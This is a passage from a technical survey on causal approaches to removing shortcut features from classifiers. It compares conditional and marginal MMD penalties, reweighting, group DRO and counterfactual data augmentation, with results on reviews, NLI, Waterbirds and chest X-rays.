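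To test for invariance, they swapped the suffixes and counted how often the predicted label changed. The conditional penalty, which matches the graph, lowered the rate of changed labels to 1.4%, and the marginal penalty to 2.8% at best. A strong marginal penalty also made the predictions stable, but it greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary data, as expected from the 80% limit above. This is an easy case for the method because the planted signal affects only a few words in each review.

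They then built two tasks with a natural nuisance, the sentiment of the review, using the star rating as a stand-in. The causal task was to predict whether a review received many helpful votes. They created an association between rating and label by using different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews. This makes the rating a direct cause of the label, whereas their graph has a hidden common cause, but the marginal condition holds either way. The anticausal task was to predict whether the product was tagged "Clothing", and they created the association by choosing which reviews to include.

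In the training data for both tasks, 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative reviews had the label 1. The test for invariance swapped positive and negative adjectives. Models with a smaller value of the MMD that matches the graph were less sensitive to the swaps. In the anticausal task, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive than no penalty did.

The researchers tested how the models would perform in new domains by varying the level of association in the test sets. A model that relied on sentiment alone would be right 70% of the time at the training level of 0.3 and 20% of the time at 0.8. Models trained without a penalty followed this pattern, and in the causal task they did worse than chance at 0.8. Models with the matching penalty kept much more of their accuracy as the association changed, though they were slightly less accurate at the training level. The test sets all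 had equal numbers of each label and differed only in the association. They provide good evidence that the method works when its conditions hold, but little evidence of how often real websites differ in this way.

The last experiment used an association already present in the MNLI dataset, not one the researchers had created. In MNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Pairs whose second sentence contains a negation such as "not" are much more likely to be contradictions. The people who created the dataset wrote sentences to fit a given label, so the task is anticausal. Veitch and colleagues took the presence of a negation word as Z and measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and negation where the model does worst. The conditional penalty raised worst-group accuracy considerably,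 with a mild loss in overall accuracy. The marginal penalty did not improve it. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer for every pair and its worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

Negation is an odd choice of nuisance, because removing "not" from a sentence usually changes its meaning. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes words like this from irrelevant ones, such as a director's name in a film review. Changing the name doesn't affect the review's sentiment, but the relation between two sentences depends on any negation in them, so a model that gave the same answer with and without "not" would often be wrong.

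The objection applies to a test that deletes the word, but much less to the penalty. In Veitch and colleagues' graph, Z stands for the writer's intention to use negation, and the label stays fixed when Z changes. Someone asked to contradict "a man is sleeping" without using a negation could write "a man is awake", and a good model should call this a contradiction, just as it should "a man is not sleeping". The conditional penalty allows a model to use "not", as long as its predictions for contradictions have the same distribution with and without negation. The better worst-group accuracy is therefore evidence that the model relies less on a shortcut, but it does not show that the predictions would stay the same if the word were edited.

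### Independence without invariance

Counterfactual invariance implies the independence conditions, but the reverse isn't true, because independence constrains only the distribution of predictions over many reviews, while invariance constrains the prediction for each review. Suppose half of the positive reviews and half of the negative reviews are long, and a model predicts "helpful" for long positive reviews and short negative ones. It predicts "helpful" for half of the reviews of each sentiment, so its predictions are independent of sentiment. But changing any review's sentiment while keeping its length the same would flip the prediction.

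Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that this problem is general, since no set of independence conditions sets a lower limit on the share of cases in which a yes-or-no prediction would stay the same if the nuisance changed. Knowing how often the model predicts "yes" does give a limit in their simplest example, with only a two-valued nuisance and a two-valued outcome. If the outcome is "yes" with probability p whatever the nuisance, the share of unchanged cases lies anywhere between |1 − 2p| and 1. When p is 0.5, every outcome could change, and when p is 0.9, at least 80% must stay the same.

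They also show that among discrete causal models that satisfy the independence conditions, the counterfactually invariant ones form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost surely not be invariant. But training does not draw models at random. In the review experiments, reducing the MMD that matched the graph also reduced sensitivity to edits, so BERT apparently did not learn contrived rules like the one about length. This evidence comes from one model and a few datasets, and a developer who needs invariance still has to test it with edited examples.

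It is harder to dismiss their further result that, for almost all causal models with only discrete variables, the only invariant functions are those whose inputs the nuisance does not influence. If the nuisance influences every variable, only a constant predictor is invariant. Graph surgery also left only a constant predictor when the whole image was a single node with a changeable mechanism. Splitting the input into parts avoids this only if some useful part is free of the nuisance. That is true of the reviews with planted suffixes, where the other words do not depend on Z. It is less obvious when Z is real sentiment, which may influence nearly every word. If it does, the Z-free part that Veitch and colleagues define could be close to empty, and a strict penalty would remove most of what the model needs.

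Several papers try to narrow the gap between independence and invariance. In *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022) give a sufficient condition for a weaker form of invariance, in which the distribution of predictions must stay the same among cases that share the same observed variables. The predictions must be independent of the nuisance and those other variables, given a set of observed variables that blocks every non-causal path to the label. The hidden noise in each case must also be recoverable from the observed values. They acknowledge that this assumption is strong and untestable, and argue that any method with such a guarantee needs one of comparable strength.

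In practice, the penalty from Quinzan and colleagues performed much like the one from Veitch and colleagues. On synthetic data from the causal graph, the two had nearly equal prediction errors and equal sensitivity to counterfactual changes. On the anticausal graph with the stronger penalty setting, Quinzan and colleagues' method had lower sensitivity (1.48 against 1.88) but higher error (1.37 against 0.99). With the weaker setting, the two were almost equally sensitive (1.69 against 1.71). In both cases a hidden common cause violated the assumptions of Quinzan and colleagues, so these results do not show how their method performs when its guarantee applies.

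*DISCO* (2025) proves that, under its assumed causal graph, if predictions are independent of the nuisances given the label, no part of the average link between the label and the predictions runs through the nuisances. This is compatible with the results of Fawkes and Evans, because changes in individual predictions can cancel out within a group. The weaker, average property may be enough for a developer who mainly cares about average accuracy under shift, but not for someone who has to justify each decision, for example under a fairness rule that depends on whether an applicant would have received the same answer had their sex been different.

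### Choosing the graph, and labelling the nuisance

Drawing a coarse graph requires few choices, but the direction of causation and the source of the association still have to be right. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no single independence condition is valid for every kind of link between label and nuisance. They distinguish four cases: the nuisance is unrelated to the label, the label causes the nuisance, the two share a hidden cause, or selection links them. They also found that the condition has to hold within each environment if the features that determine the label differ between environments. In a test on photographs of toys, three mismatched conditions gave accuracies from 72.7% to 79.7%, compared with 85.4% for the right one.

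Data from several environments can sometimes reveal how the label and the nuisance are linked. Suppose that all nuisances associated with the label are recorded and linked to it in the same way, and that the features that determine the label have the same distribution everywhere. According to Kaur and colleagues, if the label is then independent of the environment given the nuisance, the link comes from selection. If that fails but the input is independent of the environment given the nuisance and the label, the label causes the nuisance. If both fail, there is a hidden common cause. When the distribution of the features varies, the data cannot distinguish these cases and a person has to decide. Kaur and colleagues consider this easier than drawing a full graph, which is plausible, but the mixed origins of the pneumonia labels show that even the direction can be unclear.

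Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to remove the decision altogether. Their method, SaCRL, considers three candidate conditions on a network's representation φ(X):

- φ(X) is independent of the environment E given the label.
- The label is independent of E given φ(X).
- φ(X) is independent of E.

During training, the method measures how badly the representation violates each condition and gradually puts most weight on the condition that the representation can satisfy while still predicting well. This provably identifies the true structure if the environments differ enough in their inputs, in the inputs for a given label and in the labels for a given input. In the reported experiments, it recovered the structure in synthetic and partly synthetic data and did well on several image benchmarks.

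The requirement of varied environments excludes some ordinary tasks. If the input fully determines the label, the label for a given input cannot vary, and a perfect representation satisfies both of the first two conditions, so violations no longer show which structure is true. SaCRL also uses the environment in place of a nuisance attribute, though the two mean different things. Veitch and colleagues give the example of review websites, where the website is an environment but there is no reason for a prediction of review quality to be invariant to it. A developer with data from one source therefore cannot use this way of learning the structure to choose a penalty for sentiment.

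The nuisance must also be labelled. The review experiments used the star rating as a stand-in for sentiment, and for films one could use genre labels. Random errors in such labels do limited harm. If 20% of sentiment labels are wrong at random, each labelled group mixes positive and negative reviews in different proportions. The two groups have the same distribution of predictions only if the truly positive and truly negative reviews do, so the marginal penalty still targets the right condition, though with a weaker signal. Errors that depend on the text are more serious. If a program recognized genre only from actors' names, the penalty would do little about other signs of genre in reviews that mention no actors.

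The penalties above compare groups, which suits a nuisance with a few values. For a continuous nuisance, such as age, researchers use kernel measures, which use regression to estimate how the predictions and the nuisance vary together after accounting for the label. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) introduces one such measure, CIRCE. The measure that Quinzan and colleagues use needs three times as many regressions as CIRCE, and training must repeat two of them on every batch.

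*Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality* (Wang, Shu and Culotta, 2021) uses a different kind of label. Annotators marked individual words as causes of a review's sentiment ("interesting") or as spurious ("Spielberg"), and the training objective penalized large weights more heavily on the spurious words. In one example, this reduced the weight on "Spielberg" from 0.874 to 0.290 and raised the weight on "interesting" from 0.576 to 0.712. The best model gained 12% in accuracy on reviews that people had edited to reverse their sentiment. The main demonstration uses logistic regression, which gives each word its own weight. A network like BERT has no single weight for "Spielberg", whereas a penalty on the predictions works with any architecture.

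Even with the right graph and accurate labels, the penalty can remove too much. Veitch and colleagues say their main limitation is the assumption that the part of the input unaffected by the nuisance has no statistical link to it beyond those in the graph. Suppose product type influences both the sentiment of a review and its topic, because book buyers are more cheerful and also write about plots. Topic then predicts sentiment, although sentiment does not cause topic, and a marginal penalty discourages the model from using topic even where topic affects helpfulness. Training on pairs of texts that differ only in the nuisance enforces invariance directly, but Veitch and colleagues note that such pairs are hard to obtain for many language tasks.

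## Reweighting and penalties for image classifiers

Graph surgery becomes usable again if every training image is labeled with its nuisance attribute. The surgery formula for chest X-rays, P(Y) · P(X | Y, Z), includes a distribution over entire images, but a developer can avoid estimating it by weighting some training images more heavily than others. In the weighted data, disease (Y) and style (Z) are unrelated, so a classifier can learn the surgery predictor directly.

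### Surgery as a set of weights

In the anticausal graph for this case, the label and the nuisance both influence the image, and a hidden common cause links the two. The training data therefore follow the distribution P(Y, Z) · P(X | Y, Z). Suppose that each image counts in training with the weight

u(Y, Z) = P(Y) · P(Z) / P(Y, Z)

Multiplying the distribution by this weight cancels P(Y, Z) and leaves

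P(Y) · P(Z) · P(X | Y, Z)

This is the unconfounded distribution, in which images are produced as before but the label and the nuisance are independent. P(Z) is now the same for every label, so the probability of the label given the image and the nuisance is proportional to P(Y) · P(X | Y, Z), which is the surgery formula. An ordinary classifier that takes each image and its nuisance value as input, and is trained with these weights, therefore estimates the surgery predictor without any model of images.

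In a set of 1,000 bird photographs, 450 show waterbirds over water, 450 show landbirds over land, and 50 of each kind show the bird over the wrong background. A photograph with a matching background gets the weight 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.45, or about 0.56, and one with a mismatched background gets 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05 = 5. Each of the four combinations then counts as 250 photographs. A model that uses only the background classifies 90% of the photographs correctly, but those photographs carry only half of the total weight.

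The weights make the training data less informative, because 100 photographs carry half of the total weight. By a standard approximation (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares), the weighted set is about as informative as 360 equally weighted photographs. If the data had no photographs of waterbirds over land, the weight for that group would be undefined, so the method requires every label to occur with every nuisance value.

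This requirement is easier to meet than the demand that X-rays from different hospitals look alike, but it protects against less. Weighting X-rays by hospital guards against a change in which hospital treats the sicker patients. It guarantees nothing at a hospital missing from the training data. The weights can also become extreme. With the pneumonia rates in Zech and colleagues' data, an X-ray showing pneumonia would count 28.5 times as much if it came from the NIH as from Mount Sinai.

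Another difficulty is that images usually arrive without a nuisance label after training. A classifier that sees only the image learns an average over nuisance values, P(Y) · Σ P(Z) · P(X | Y, Z), summed over Z. Whether this average is still stable depends on how the label and the nuisance combine in the image.

### Weights and a penalty together

In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) use a causal graph in which the label influences the image only through a hidden part X*, such as the shape of the bird. They assume that some unknown function of the image recovers X* exactly. For photographs, this means that the bird's shape stays visible over any background. A scanner that blurred the shadows in the lungs would violate the assumption.

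In the unconfounded distribution, the background then carries no information about the label beyond what X* provides, so the best classifier depends only on X*. Its error depends on P(Y) and P(X* | Y) but not on the nuisance, so it stays the same when the link between label and nuisance changes, as long as P(Y) does not change. The classifier also needs no nuisance labels at test time.

With unlimited data the weights alone would produce this classifier. With the equivalent of 360 photographs, a large network can still fit accidents of the few heavily weighted images. Makar and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between distributions from the previous section, and minimize

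Σ u · loss(f(X), Y) + α · MMD²( φ(X) for Z=0, φ(X) for Z=1 )

where φ(X) is the network's representation of the image, α sets the strength of the penalty, and the MMD uses the same weights as the loss. For an anticausal graph, Veitch and colleagues derived a penalty conditional on the label. Once the weights have removed the link between label and nuisance, the simpler marginal penalty is also valid.

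Without the weights, the penalty would limit accuracy on the bird photographs to 60%, for the reason given in the previous section. Makar and colleagues prove a version of this result for linear models and conclude that the unweighted penalty trades accuracy for invariance.

With the weights, the penalty excludes only classifiers that a developer would not want. To estimate how much this helps, Makar and colleagues compare upper bounds on the flexibility of linear models. A model's flexibility limits how far its error on new images can exceed its training error. Let b be how much the images vary along the direction in which the two backgrounds differ on average, and a be how much they vary in all other directions. With an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, the bound is proportional to √(a² + b²) / √n for n images. Adding an exact MMD constraint reduces it to a / √n. If b is three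 times a, the bound shrinks by a factor of √10, as it would with ten times as many images. These bounds are for linear models trained on data that are already unconfounded, so the improvement for a real network could be much smaller.

They also prove that if the MMD in the unconfounded distribution is at most τ, a model's error under any other link is at most 2τ higher, provided that the representation determines the label. The bound holds for the true MMD, but a network can overfit the penalty, so that the MMD is near zero on the training images and larger on new ones. They therefore discard every setting whose MMD on held-out folds differs significantly from zero, then choose the most accurate of the rest. This procedure needs no data from the place where the model will be used.

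The first experiment used a version of Waterbirds, a benchmark from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) made by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of water or land. Makar and colleagues used gulls and warblers, matched 90% of training birds to their usual background, and varied this share in the test images. The combined method did best overall, and its lead grew as the test share moved further from 90%. Among the methods without an MMD penalty, weighting with an L2 penalty did best. The unweighted MMD penalty gave a fairly stable but inaccurate model. When the training data had no link between bird and background, the penalty still improved results, as the theory predicts. This gain disappeared when Makar and colleagues put back the ambiguous backgrounds they had removed for the main experiment, such as small ponds that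 mostly reflect trees.

The conditional penalty also did worse than the combined method, even though it fits the graph. Makar and colleagues suspect that the penalty is hard to estimate in small batches, because it compares images separately for each label. If 10% of images have the label 1, a batch of 16 contains about two such images, too few to compare two backgrounds.

Their medical task was to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public dataset, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. They removed healthy women from the training data until 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. The table gives the AUC on test data with the same link between sex and pneumonia, and on test data in which half of each sex had pneumonia.

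| Method | Same link as in training | Link removed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and marginal MMD penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Conditional MMD penalty, no weights | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Marginal MMD penalty, no weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Weights and L2 penalty | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary training with L2 penalty | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The ordinary model is a weak baseline. A model that recognized only each patient's sex would score about 0.86 when the link is the same as in training, so a network free to use that shortcut should score at least as high. The ordinary model averaged 0.71 over five runs, with a standard error of 0.063, which suggests that training was unstable. Weights alone are a fairer baseline, and adding the penalty to them raised the score by 0.06 when the link was removed.

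### When no part of the image is free of the nuisance

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, drop the assumption that the image contains a recoverable part free of the nuisance. In one example, the input is two numbers, Y − Z plus noise and Y + Z plus less noise, where Y is the label and Z is the nuisance. In the unconfounded distribution, the best classifier uses both numbers but gives more weight to the less noisy one, so the nuisance does not cancel. If the nuisance later comes to average 2Y, then Y − Z averages −Y, and the classifier uses that number in the wrong direction. The sum of the two numbers is 2Y plus noise, which does not contain the nuisance.

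They call a representation r(X) uncorrelating if, in the unconfounded distribution, knowing the nuisance would not improve a prediction of the label from r(X). The sum has this property. For any such representation, the predictor is

P(Y | r(X)) ∝ P(Y) · P(r(X) | Y, Z)

and the result is the same whichever value of Z one inserts. This is the surgery formula with the representation in place of the image, and it needs no nuisance label after training. Puli and colleagues prove that such a predictor does at least as well as the base rate under every link between label and nuisance. They also prove that the uncorrelating representation with the most information about the label in the unconfounded distribution is the best of its kind under all links at once. P(Y) again has to stay fixed or be known.

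Their method, NuRD (Nuisance-Randomized Distillation), first approximates the unconfounded distribution, then trains a representation while penalizing dependence between the nuisance and the pair of label and representation. An auxiliary network estimates this dependence. Because the label and the nuisance are independent in this distribution, the penalty is zero exactly when the representation is independent of the nuisance given the label. Veitch and colleagues' conditional penalty enforces the same condition, since reweighting does not change the distribution of images within any combination of label and nuisance.

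In practice, the methods differ most in their choice of nuisance. Puli and colleagues use the border of the image, which needs no human labeling. For Waterbirds, the border is everything outside the central 196 × 196 square of a 224 × 224 photograph, and for X-rays it is a four-pixel strip along the edge of a 32 × 32 image. The border shows much of the background, and on an X-ray it contains traces of the scanner but no lungs. To obtain the weights, they train a classifier to predict the label from the border and divide P(Y) by its output, because P(Y) · P(Z) / P(Y, Z) equals P(Y) / P(Y | Z). A developer can therefore correct for a style that nobody recorded, provided that the style can be detected from the border and the border does not contain the object.

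Puli and colleagues also tried the direct approach that graph surgery seems to require. They trained a model to generate images from a label and a nuisance value, then used it to generate data in which the label and nuisance value were unrelated. The next table gives accuracy on test data in which their relationship was reversed from training.

| Task | Ordinary training | Generated images | Weights | Reference |
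|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 10% | 68% | 75% | 75%, the limit without colour |
| Waterbirds | 66% | chance on real photographs | 83% | 90%, trained without the link |
| Pneumonia, two hospital datasets | 37% | 41% | 61% | 50%, guessing |

Weighting outperformed generated images in every comparison, although the generator for Waterbirds had only about 3,500 training photographs. Puli and colleagues chose all settings on held-out training data, so these results required no knowledge of the link in the test data. The X-ray result is the most relevant to hospitals and the least impressive. In the training data, 90% of pneumonia cases came from one dataset and 90% of healthy cases from the other. The weighted model was 61% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, on very small images and a test set of 400. A scanner affects the whole image, and the border may show only some of its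 effects.

### Choosing a penalty for each attribute

Kaur and colleagues extend the use of penalties to several attributes at once, each of which can have any of the four relations to the label listed in the previous section. In one of their examples, satellite images labelled by land use, the year is unrelated to the label, but the region shares a cause with it because data are easier to collect in some places than in others. In another, Waterbirds, the label causes the background because the dataset's creators chose each background based on the bird.

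They assume that hidden features of the image determine the label, and they require the representation to satisfy the independences that the graph implies for those features. As in Veitch and colleagues' analysis, the representation must be independent of the attribute without conditioning on the label if a hidden common cause links the two, and independent of the attribute given the label if selection links them. Independence given the label is also required if the label causes the attribute. No single condition fits all these cases, and this is the whole proof that none works for every dataset.

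The proof depends on the direction of causation. In their supplement, Kaur and colleagues repeat the derivation for the anticausal graph, where the label influences the features. In that graph, independence given the label and the environment holds for all four relations. So a developer who is sure that the label causes the image can always use the conditional penalty. Classifying each attribute matters only when the features cause the label.

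CACM (Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization), an algorithm by Kaur and colleagues, has two phases. In the first, a person supplies either the relation of each attribute to the label or a complete causal graph. Given a complete graph, the algorithm uses d-separation to check whether each attribute is independent of the hidden features. If an attribute is not, the algorithm searches for a set of other recorded variables that makes it independent when conditioned on. In the second phase, it adds one MMD penalty per attribute to the training loss, computed within groups that share the same values of the conditioning variables. Kaur and colleagues prove that the resulting conditions are necessary for a predictor whose error stays constant. The conditions are not sufficient, and in particular they cannot remove the influence of an unrecorded attribute.

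On coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, colour matched the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. A random quarter of the labels were wrong, so a model that ignored colour could reach at most 75%. CACM reached 70.4%, IRM scored 50.0%, no better than guessing, and ordinary training (ERM) scored 30.9%. On small NORB, the photographs of toys from the previous section, lighting was the shortcut. CACM scored 85.4%, ERM 65.5% and the best of the other methods 66.7%. On Waterbirds, CACM had a worst-group accuracy of 84.5% and the next best method 78.5%.

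Kaur and colleagues tuned the settings of every method on validation data that followed the distribution of the test environment, and for Waterbirds they also used such data to decide when to stop training. This treats all methods alike, but the accuracies describe what is possible for someone who already has labelled images from the new setting, and a real developer may not have them. Makar and colleagues and Puli and colleagues did not use such images.

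### What the graph adds to the labels

CACM's advantage could come from the causal graph or simply from having labels for the nuisance attribute. On small NORB, the other methods received only the images and the environment, while CACM also received the lighting condition of each photograph. The three mismatched conditions from the previous section also used the lighting labels, and even the worst of them beat every method without the labels. The right condition scored 5.7 points higher than the best mismatched one. Its accuracy also hardly changed as the penalty grew, while accuracy with a wrong condition fell below 40%.

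On Waterbirds, Kaur and colleagues defined the environments for most of the other methods by background, which gave those methods the same information as CACM. One of them, conditional MMD, makes the representation independent of the background given the label, which is the condition that CACM derives from the graph. It scored 77.0%, 7.5 points below CACM. The graph cannot explain a difference between two methods that enforce the same condition, so some of CACM's lead must come from the implementation, such as how it estimates the penalty. The second-best method, at 78.5%, enforces independence without conditioning on the label, which is the wrong condition here.

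Sagawa and colleagues use the same labels without a graph. Their method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), divides the training data into groups, one for each combination of label and nuisance, and minimizes the average loss of whichever group currently does worst. Each training step gives more weight to groups with a high loss, then updates the network using those weights.

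Group DRO does little for a network trained in the usual way, because large networks can classify every training image correctly, which leaves no group with any loss to reduce. The weights described in earlier sections have the same problem, since a network that fits every image perfectly does so whatever the weights are. On Waterbirds, group DRO with standard settings classified all the training images correctly and reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% on new images, against 60.0% for ordinary training. Raising the L2 penalty from 0.0001 to 1.0 stopped the network from fitting every training image. This increased group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 84.6% but reduced that of ordinary training to 21.3%, because ordinary training under a strong penalty fits the common groups at the expense of the rare ones. Stopping training early had a similar effect, with 86.0% for group DRO and 6.7% for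 ordinary training.

After a wider search over settings, Sagawa and colleagues compared the worst-group accuracy of group DRO with that of group balancing, which draws training examples from every group equally often.

| Method | Birds (Waterbirds) | Hair colour (CelebA) | Sentence pairs (MNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Group balancing | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
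| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is linked to gender. Balancing recovered most of the lost performance on both image tasks. On the sentence pairs, where the nuisance is a negation word, balancing did slightly worse than ordinary training, apparently because it emphasized the rarest group at the expense of the others.

Group balancing gives the 1,000 bird photographs the same weights as surgery does, because half of the birds are waterbirds and half of the backgrounds are water. When one label is rarer, balancing makes the two labels equally common, whereas the surgery weights preserve their base rates. A developer who balances groups may therefore already be training on the unconfounded distribution without having drawn a graph.

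In CACM's comparison, group DRO scored 70.4% on Waterbirds, 21 points below the best result in the original group DRO paper. Kaur and colleagues do not explain the gap. Their search allowed an L2 penalty of at most 0.01, a hundredth of the value that worked for Sagawa and colleagues. This probably explains only part of the gap, because they also stopped training at the best point on the validation data, and early stopping was enough to reach 86.0% in the original experiments. They also used a different optimizer and tried only 20 random settings per run. CACM's 84.5% is below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues report for group DRO and the 88.0% they report for plain balancing. Both teams tuned on validation images with group labels, so the higher figures do not come from an unfair information advantage. However, the two teams searched different settings, and no single experiment here has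 all of these methods tuned equally well.

Last-layer retraining uses group labels but requires nuisance labels for only a small set of images. The developer trains a network normally and then refits only its final layer on that set, in which every group is equally common. The approach depends on the original network having learned the shape of the bird as well as the background, because the new layer can use only features the network already computes.

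These results give little reason to think the graph helps much on Waterbirds. Still, group DRO relies on a causal assumption of its own, that the distribution of images within each group, P(X | Y, Z), does not change. The anticausal graph implies this, but the causal graph does not. Under this assumption, group DRO protects against any change in the proportions of the training groups, including changes in P(Y), which surgery weights do not cover.

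In the invented reviews from the previous section, 62.5% of the helpful positive reviews are well written at a site where all positive reviews are about books, compared with 75% at a site where no positive reviews are. The makeup of this group differs between the sites, and no mixture of the groups from the first site can reproduce that difference. For such tasks, a developer needs the graph to know that balancing groups is not enough and that the marginal penalty is the appropriate one.

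### More than one shortcut

Every method in this section removes only shortcuts that someone has identified, and removing one can make a model depend more on another. Li and colleagues found this effect, according to *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey mainly about language models. The survey describes the interaction of several shortcuts as an open research problem, especially when some are unknown.

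Balancing the data for one shortcut can make the best classifier stop using the object. Suppose the object in an image identifies the label 75% of the time, and two shortcuts, background and lighting, each agree with the label 90% of the time. The three are independent of one another given the label. The best classifier follows the shortcuts when they agree and the object when they disagree. If a developer balances the data for background only, the background no longer predicts the label, but lighting still does so 90% of the time. The best classifier then always follows lighting and never uses the object.

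The model is then deployed where lighting agrees with the label only 10% of the time, while the background's relationship to the label is unchanged. The original classifier is right 70.5% of the time, because the background often contradicts the lighting and the object then determines the prediction. The corrected classifier is right 10% of the time, so the developer's correction caused most of the loss in accuracy.

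Kaur and colleagues' experiments show how much harder the problem becomes with several attributes, even when those attributes are recorded. When the digits varied in both colour and rotation, CACM scored 54.1% and no other method reached 50%, the level of guessing. Adding weather to Waterbirds lowered CACM's worst-group accuracy from 84.5% to 70.5%, and the next best method scored 64.7%. (A supplementary table in the same paper gives CACM 84.5% on this harder task too, which looks like a copying error.) The training images were either normal or darkened, regardless of the bird, and all the test images had rain, a condition the models had never seen, so the weather result does not show that one shortcut replaced another.

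In the calculation above, the developer could balance both shortcuts together with the weight P(Y) · P(Z₁, Z₂) / P(Y, Z₁, Z₂), where Z₁ is the background and Z₂ the lighting. But among 1,000 images, only five of each label would have both shortcuts suggesting the wrong label, and each of those ten images would have a weight of 41. Group methods also run short of images, since a binary label and five binary shortcuts make 64 groups. Separate penalties for each attribute divide the data less finely, but they require someone to name and label every shortcut.

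## Using the graph to edit the training data

Weights and penalties make better use of existing examples. A developer can also use a causal graph to decide which new examples to make. If the background (Z) affects a photograph but not its label (Y), the developer can replace the water behind a waterbird with forest and keep the label. After enough of these edits, every kind of bird appears over every background, and the background no longer predicts the label. Researchers call this counterfactual data augmentation.

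### What the edits have to achieve

Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, state the idea as a training objective. They use the anticausal graph from the previous section. For each of N training examples, the developer makes a version xᵢ(z) for each of the K values of Z, then minimizes the average loss over all versions:

(1 / NK) · Σᵢ Σ_z loss( f(xᵢ(z)), yᵢ )

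The label yᵢ is the same in every version. If each version is exactly what the example would have been with that value of Z, this average estimates the model's error under the distribution

P(Y) · (1/K) · P(X | Y, Z)

The edits simulate an intervention on Z. They produce the same unconfounded distribution as the surgery weights, except that all values of Z are equally common.

The editor must change only what Z influences. If an edit that moves a bird to a forest also reshapes its beak, the old label may be wrong. The edits must also cover the values of Z that the model will be used on, because a network trained on birds over water and forest may still be affected by snow. As with the weights, the bird's shape must remain recoverable from every version and P(Y) must stay fixed. Under these conditions the best classifier has the same stable error as in the previous section, and Feder and colleagues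 prove that no classifier has a lower worst-case error.

In the previous section, weighting the 1,000 bird photographs left a set about as informative as 360. Editing adds a copy of each photograph with the other background, which makes 2,000 photographs, 500 for each combination of bird and background. The copies show the same 1,000 birds, but they add information about how a photograph changes when its background does.

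Feder and colleagues bound the error of a classifier trained on imperfectly edited examples. Their bound is the sum of the training error, a term that shrinks as 1/√N, and the average distance between the edited examples and the true counterfactuals. The corresponding bound for reweighting the data has no distance term, but it loosens as the link between label and nuisance gets stronger. Editing therefore has the advantage when the link is strong and the editor is good. The proof also adds the best classifier's errors on real and edited examples to the editing bound, so that bound is loose for any hard task.

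### Edits written by people

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) paid online workers to revise film reviews as little as possible until each one expressed the opposite opinion. The workers changed the text that determined the label and kept nuisances such as the genre or the director's name, which then occurred equally often in positive and negative reviews. Nobody had to list the nuisances, because the workers only had to recognize what makes a review positive.

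Each of the 1,707 training reviews needed its own rewrite. Wang and Culotta tried to automate this work in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020). Their program first fits a simple classifier that gives each word a weight. For each heavily weighted word, it looks for two reviews with opposite labels that are almost identical apart from that word. "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book" are such a pair, so the program treats "amazing" as a cause of the label. It then replaces the causal words in each review with antonyms and reverses the label.

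In one set of Kindle reviews, "free" predicted a negative rating because disappointed readers often mentioned that a book had cost nothing. Adding a positive copy of "a free book that sounded boring", with "boring" changed to "interesting", puts "free" under both ratings, so it no longer predicts either. Ordinary classifiers lost 10 to 37 points of accuracy on reviews that people had edited to reverse the label. Adding automatically edited reviews to the training data raised accuracy on the human-edited reviews by 12 to 25 points. A list of 50 causal words chosen by a person worked about as well as the 1,700 human rewrites. But the test reviews were also edited to reverse the label, so these gains are weak evidence about reviews from another website.

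Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested generalization more directly, in natural language inference, the sentence-pair task described earlier. They found that counterfactually augmented training data from SNLI, a dataset of such pairs, did not improve generalization compared with unaugmented data. They kept the amount of training data roughly equal, which matters because the time a worker spends editing an example could go into writing a new one.

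Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) replied indirectly in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. They reasoned from a linear model that noise in the causal features pushes a classifier towards the spurious ones, while noise in the spurious features pushes it towards the causal ones. Scrambling the words that editors had changed should therefore hurt accuracy in new domains, and scrambling the other words should help, at least relatively. Their experiments largely supported this, which is good evidence that the editors found the right words. The experiments do not show that editing is a better use of a budget than collecting more text, which is what the negative result had called into question.

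Edits that reverse the label can also teach a model to ignore good evidence. Suppose negative book reviews contain the word "boring" and also say that the reader gave up halfway. If an editor changes only "boring" to "interesting", the new review is labeled positive but still says that the reader gave up. In the original and edited reviews together, giving up is equally common under both labels, so the classifier learns to ignore it. That classifier then has little evidence to use on a website where readers describe what they did and use few adjectives. A careful person would rewrite both parts of the review, but a program that swaps words from a list would change only the adjective.

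### Rewriting clinical notes

Feder and colleagues edit the nuisance instead. In their main application, a model predicts facts about patients from hospital notes, and Z is the caregiver who wrote the note. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain staff, so a caregiver's writing style can predict the diagnosis. They try to estimate what each note would have looked like if a different caregiver had written it.

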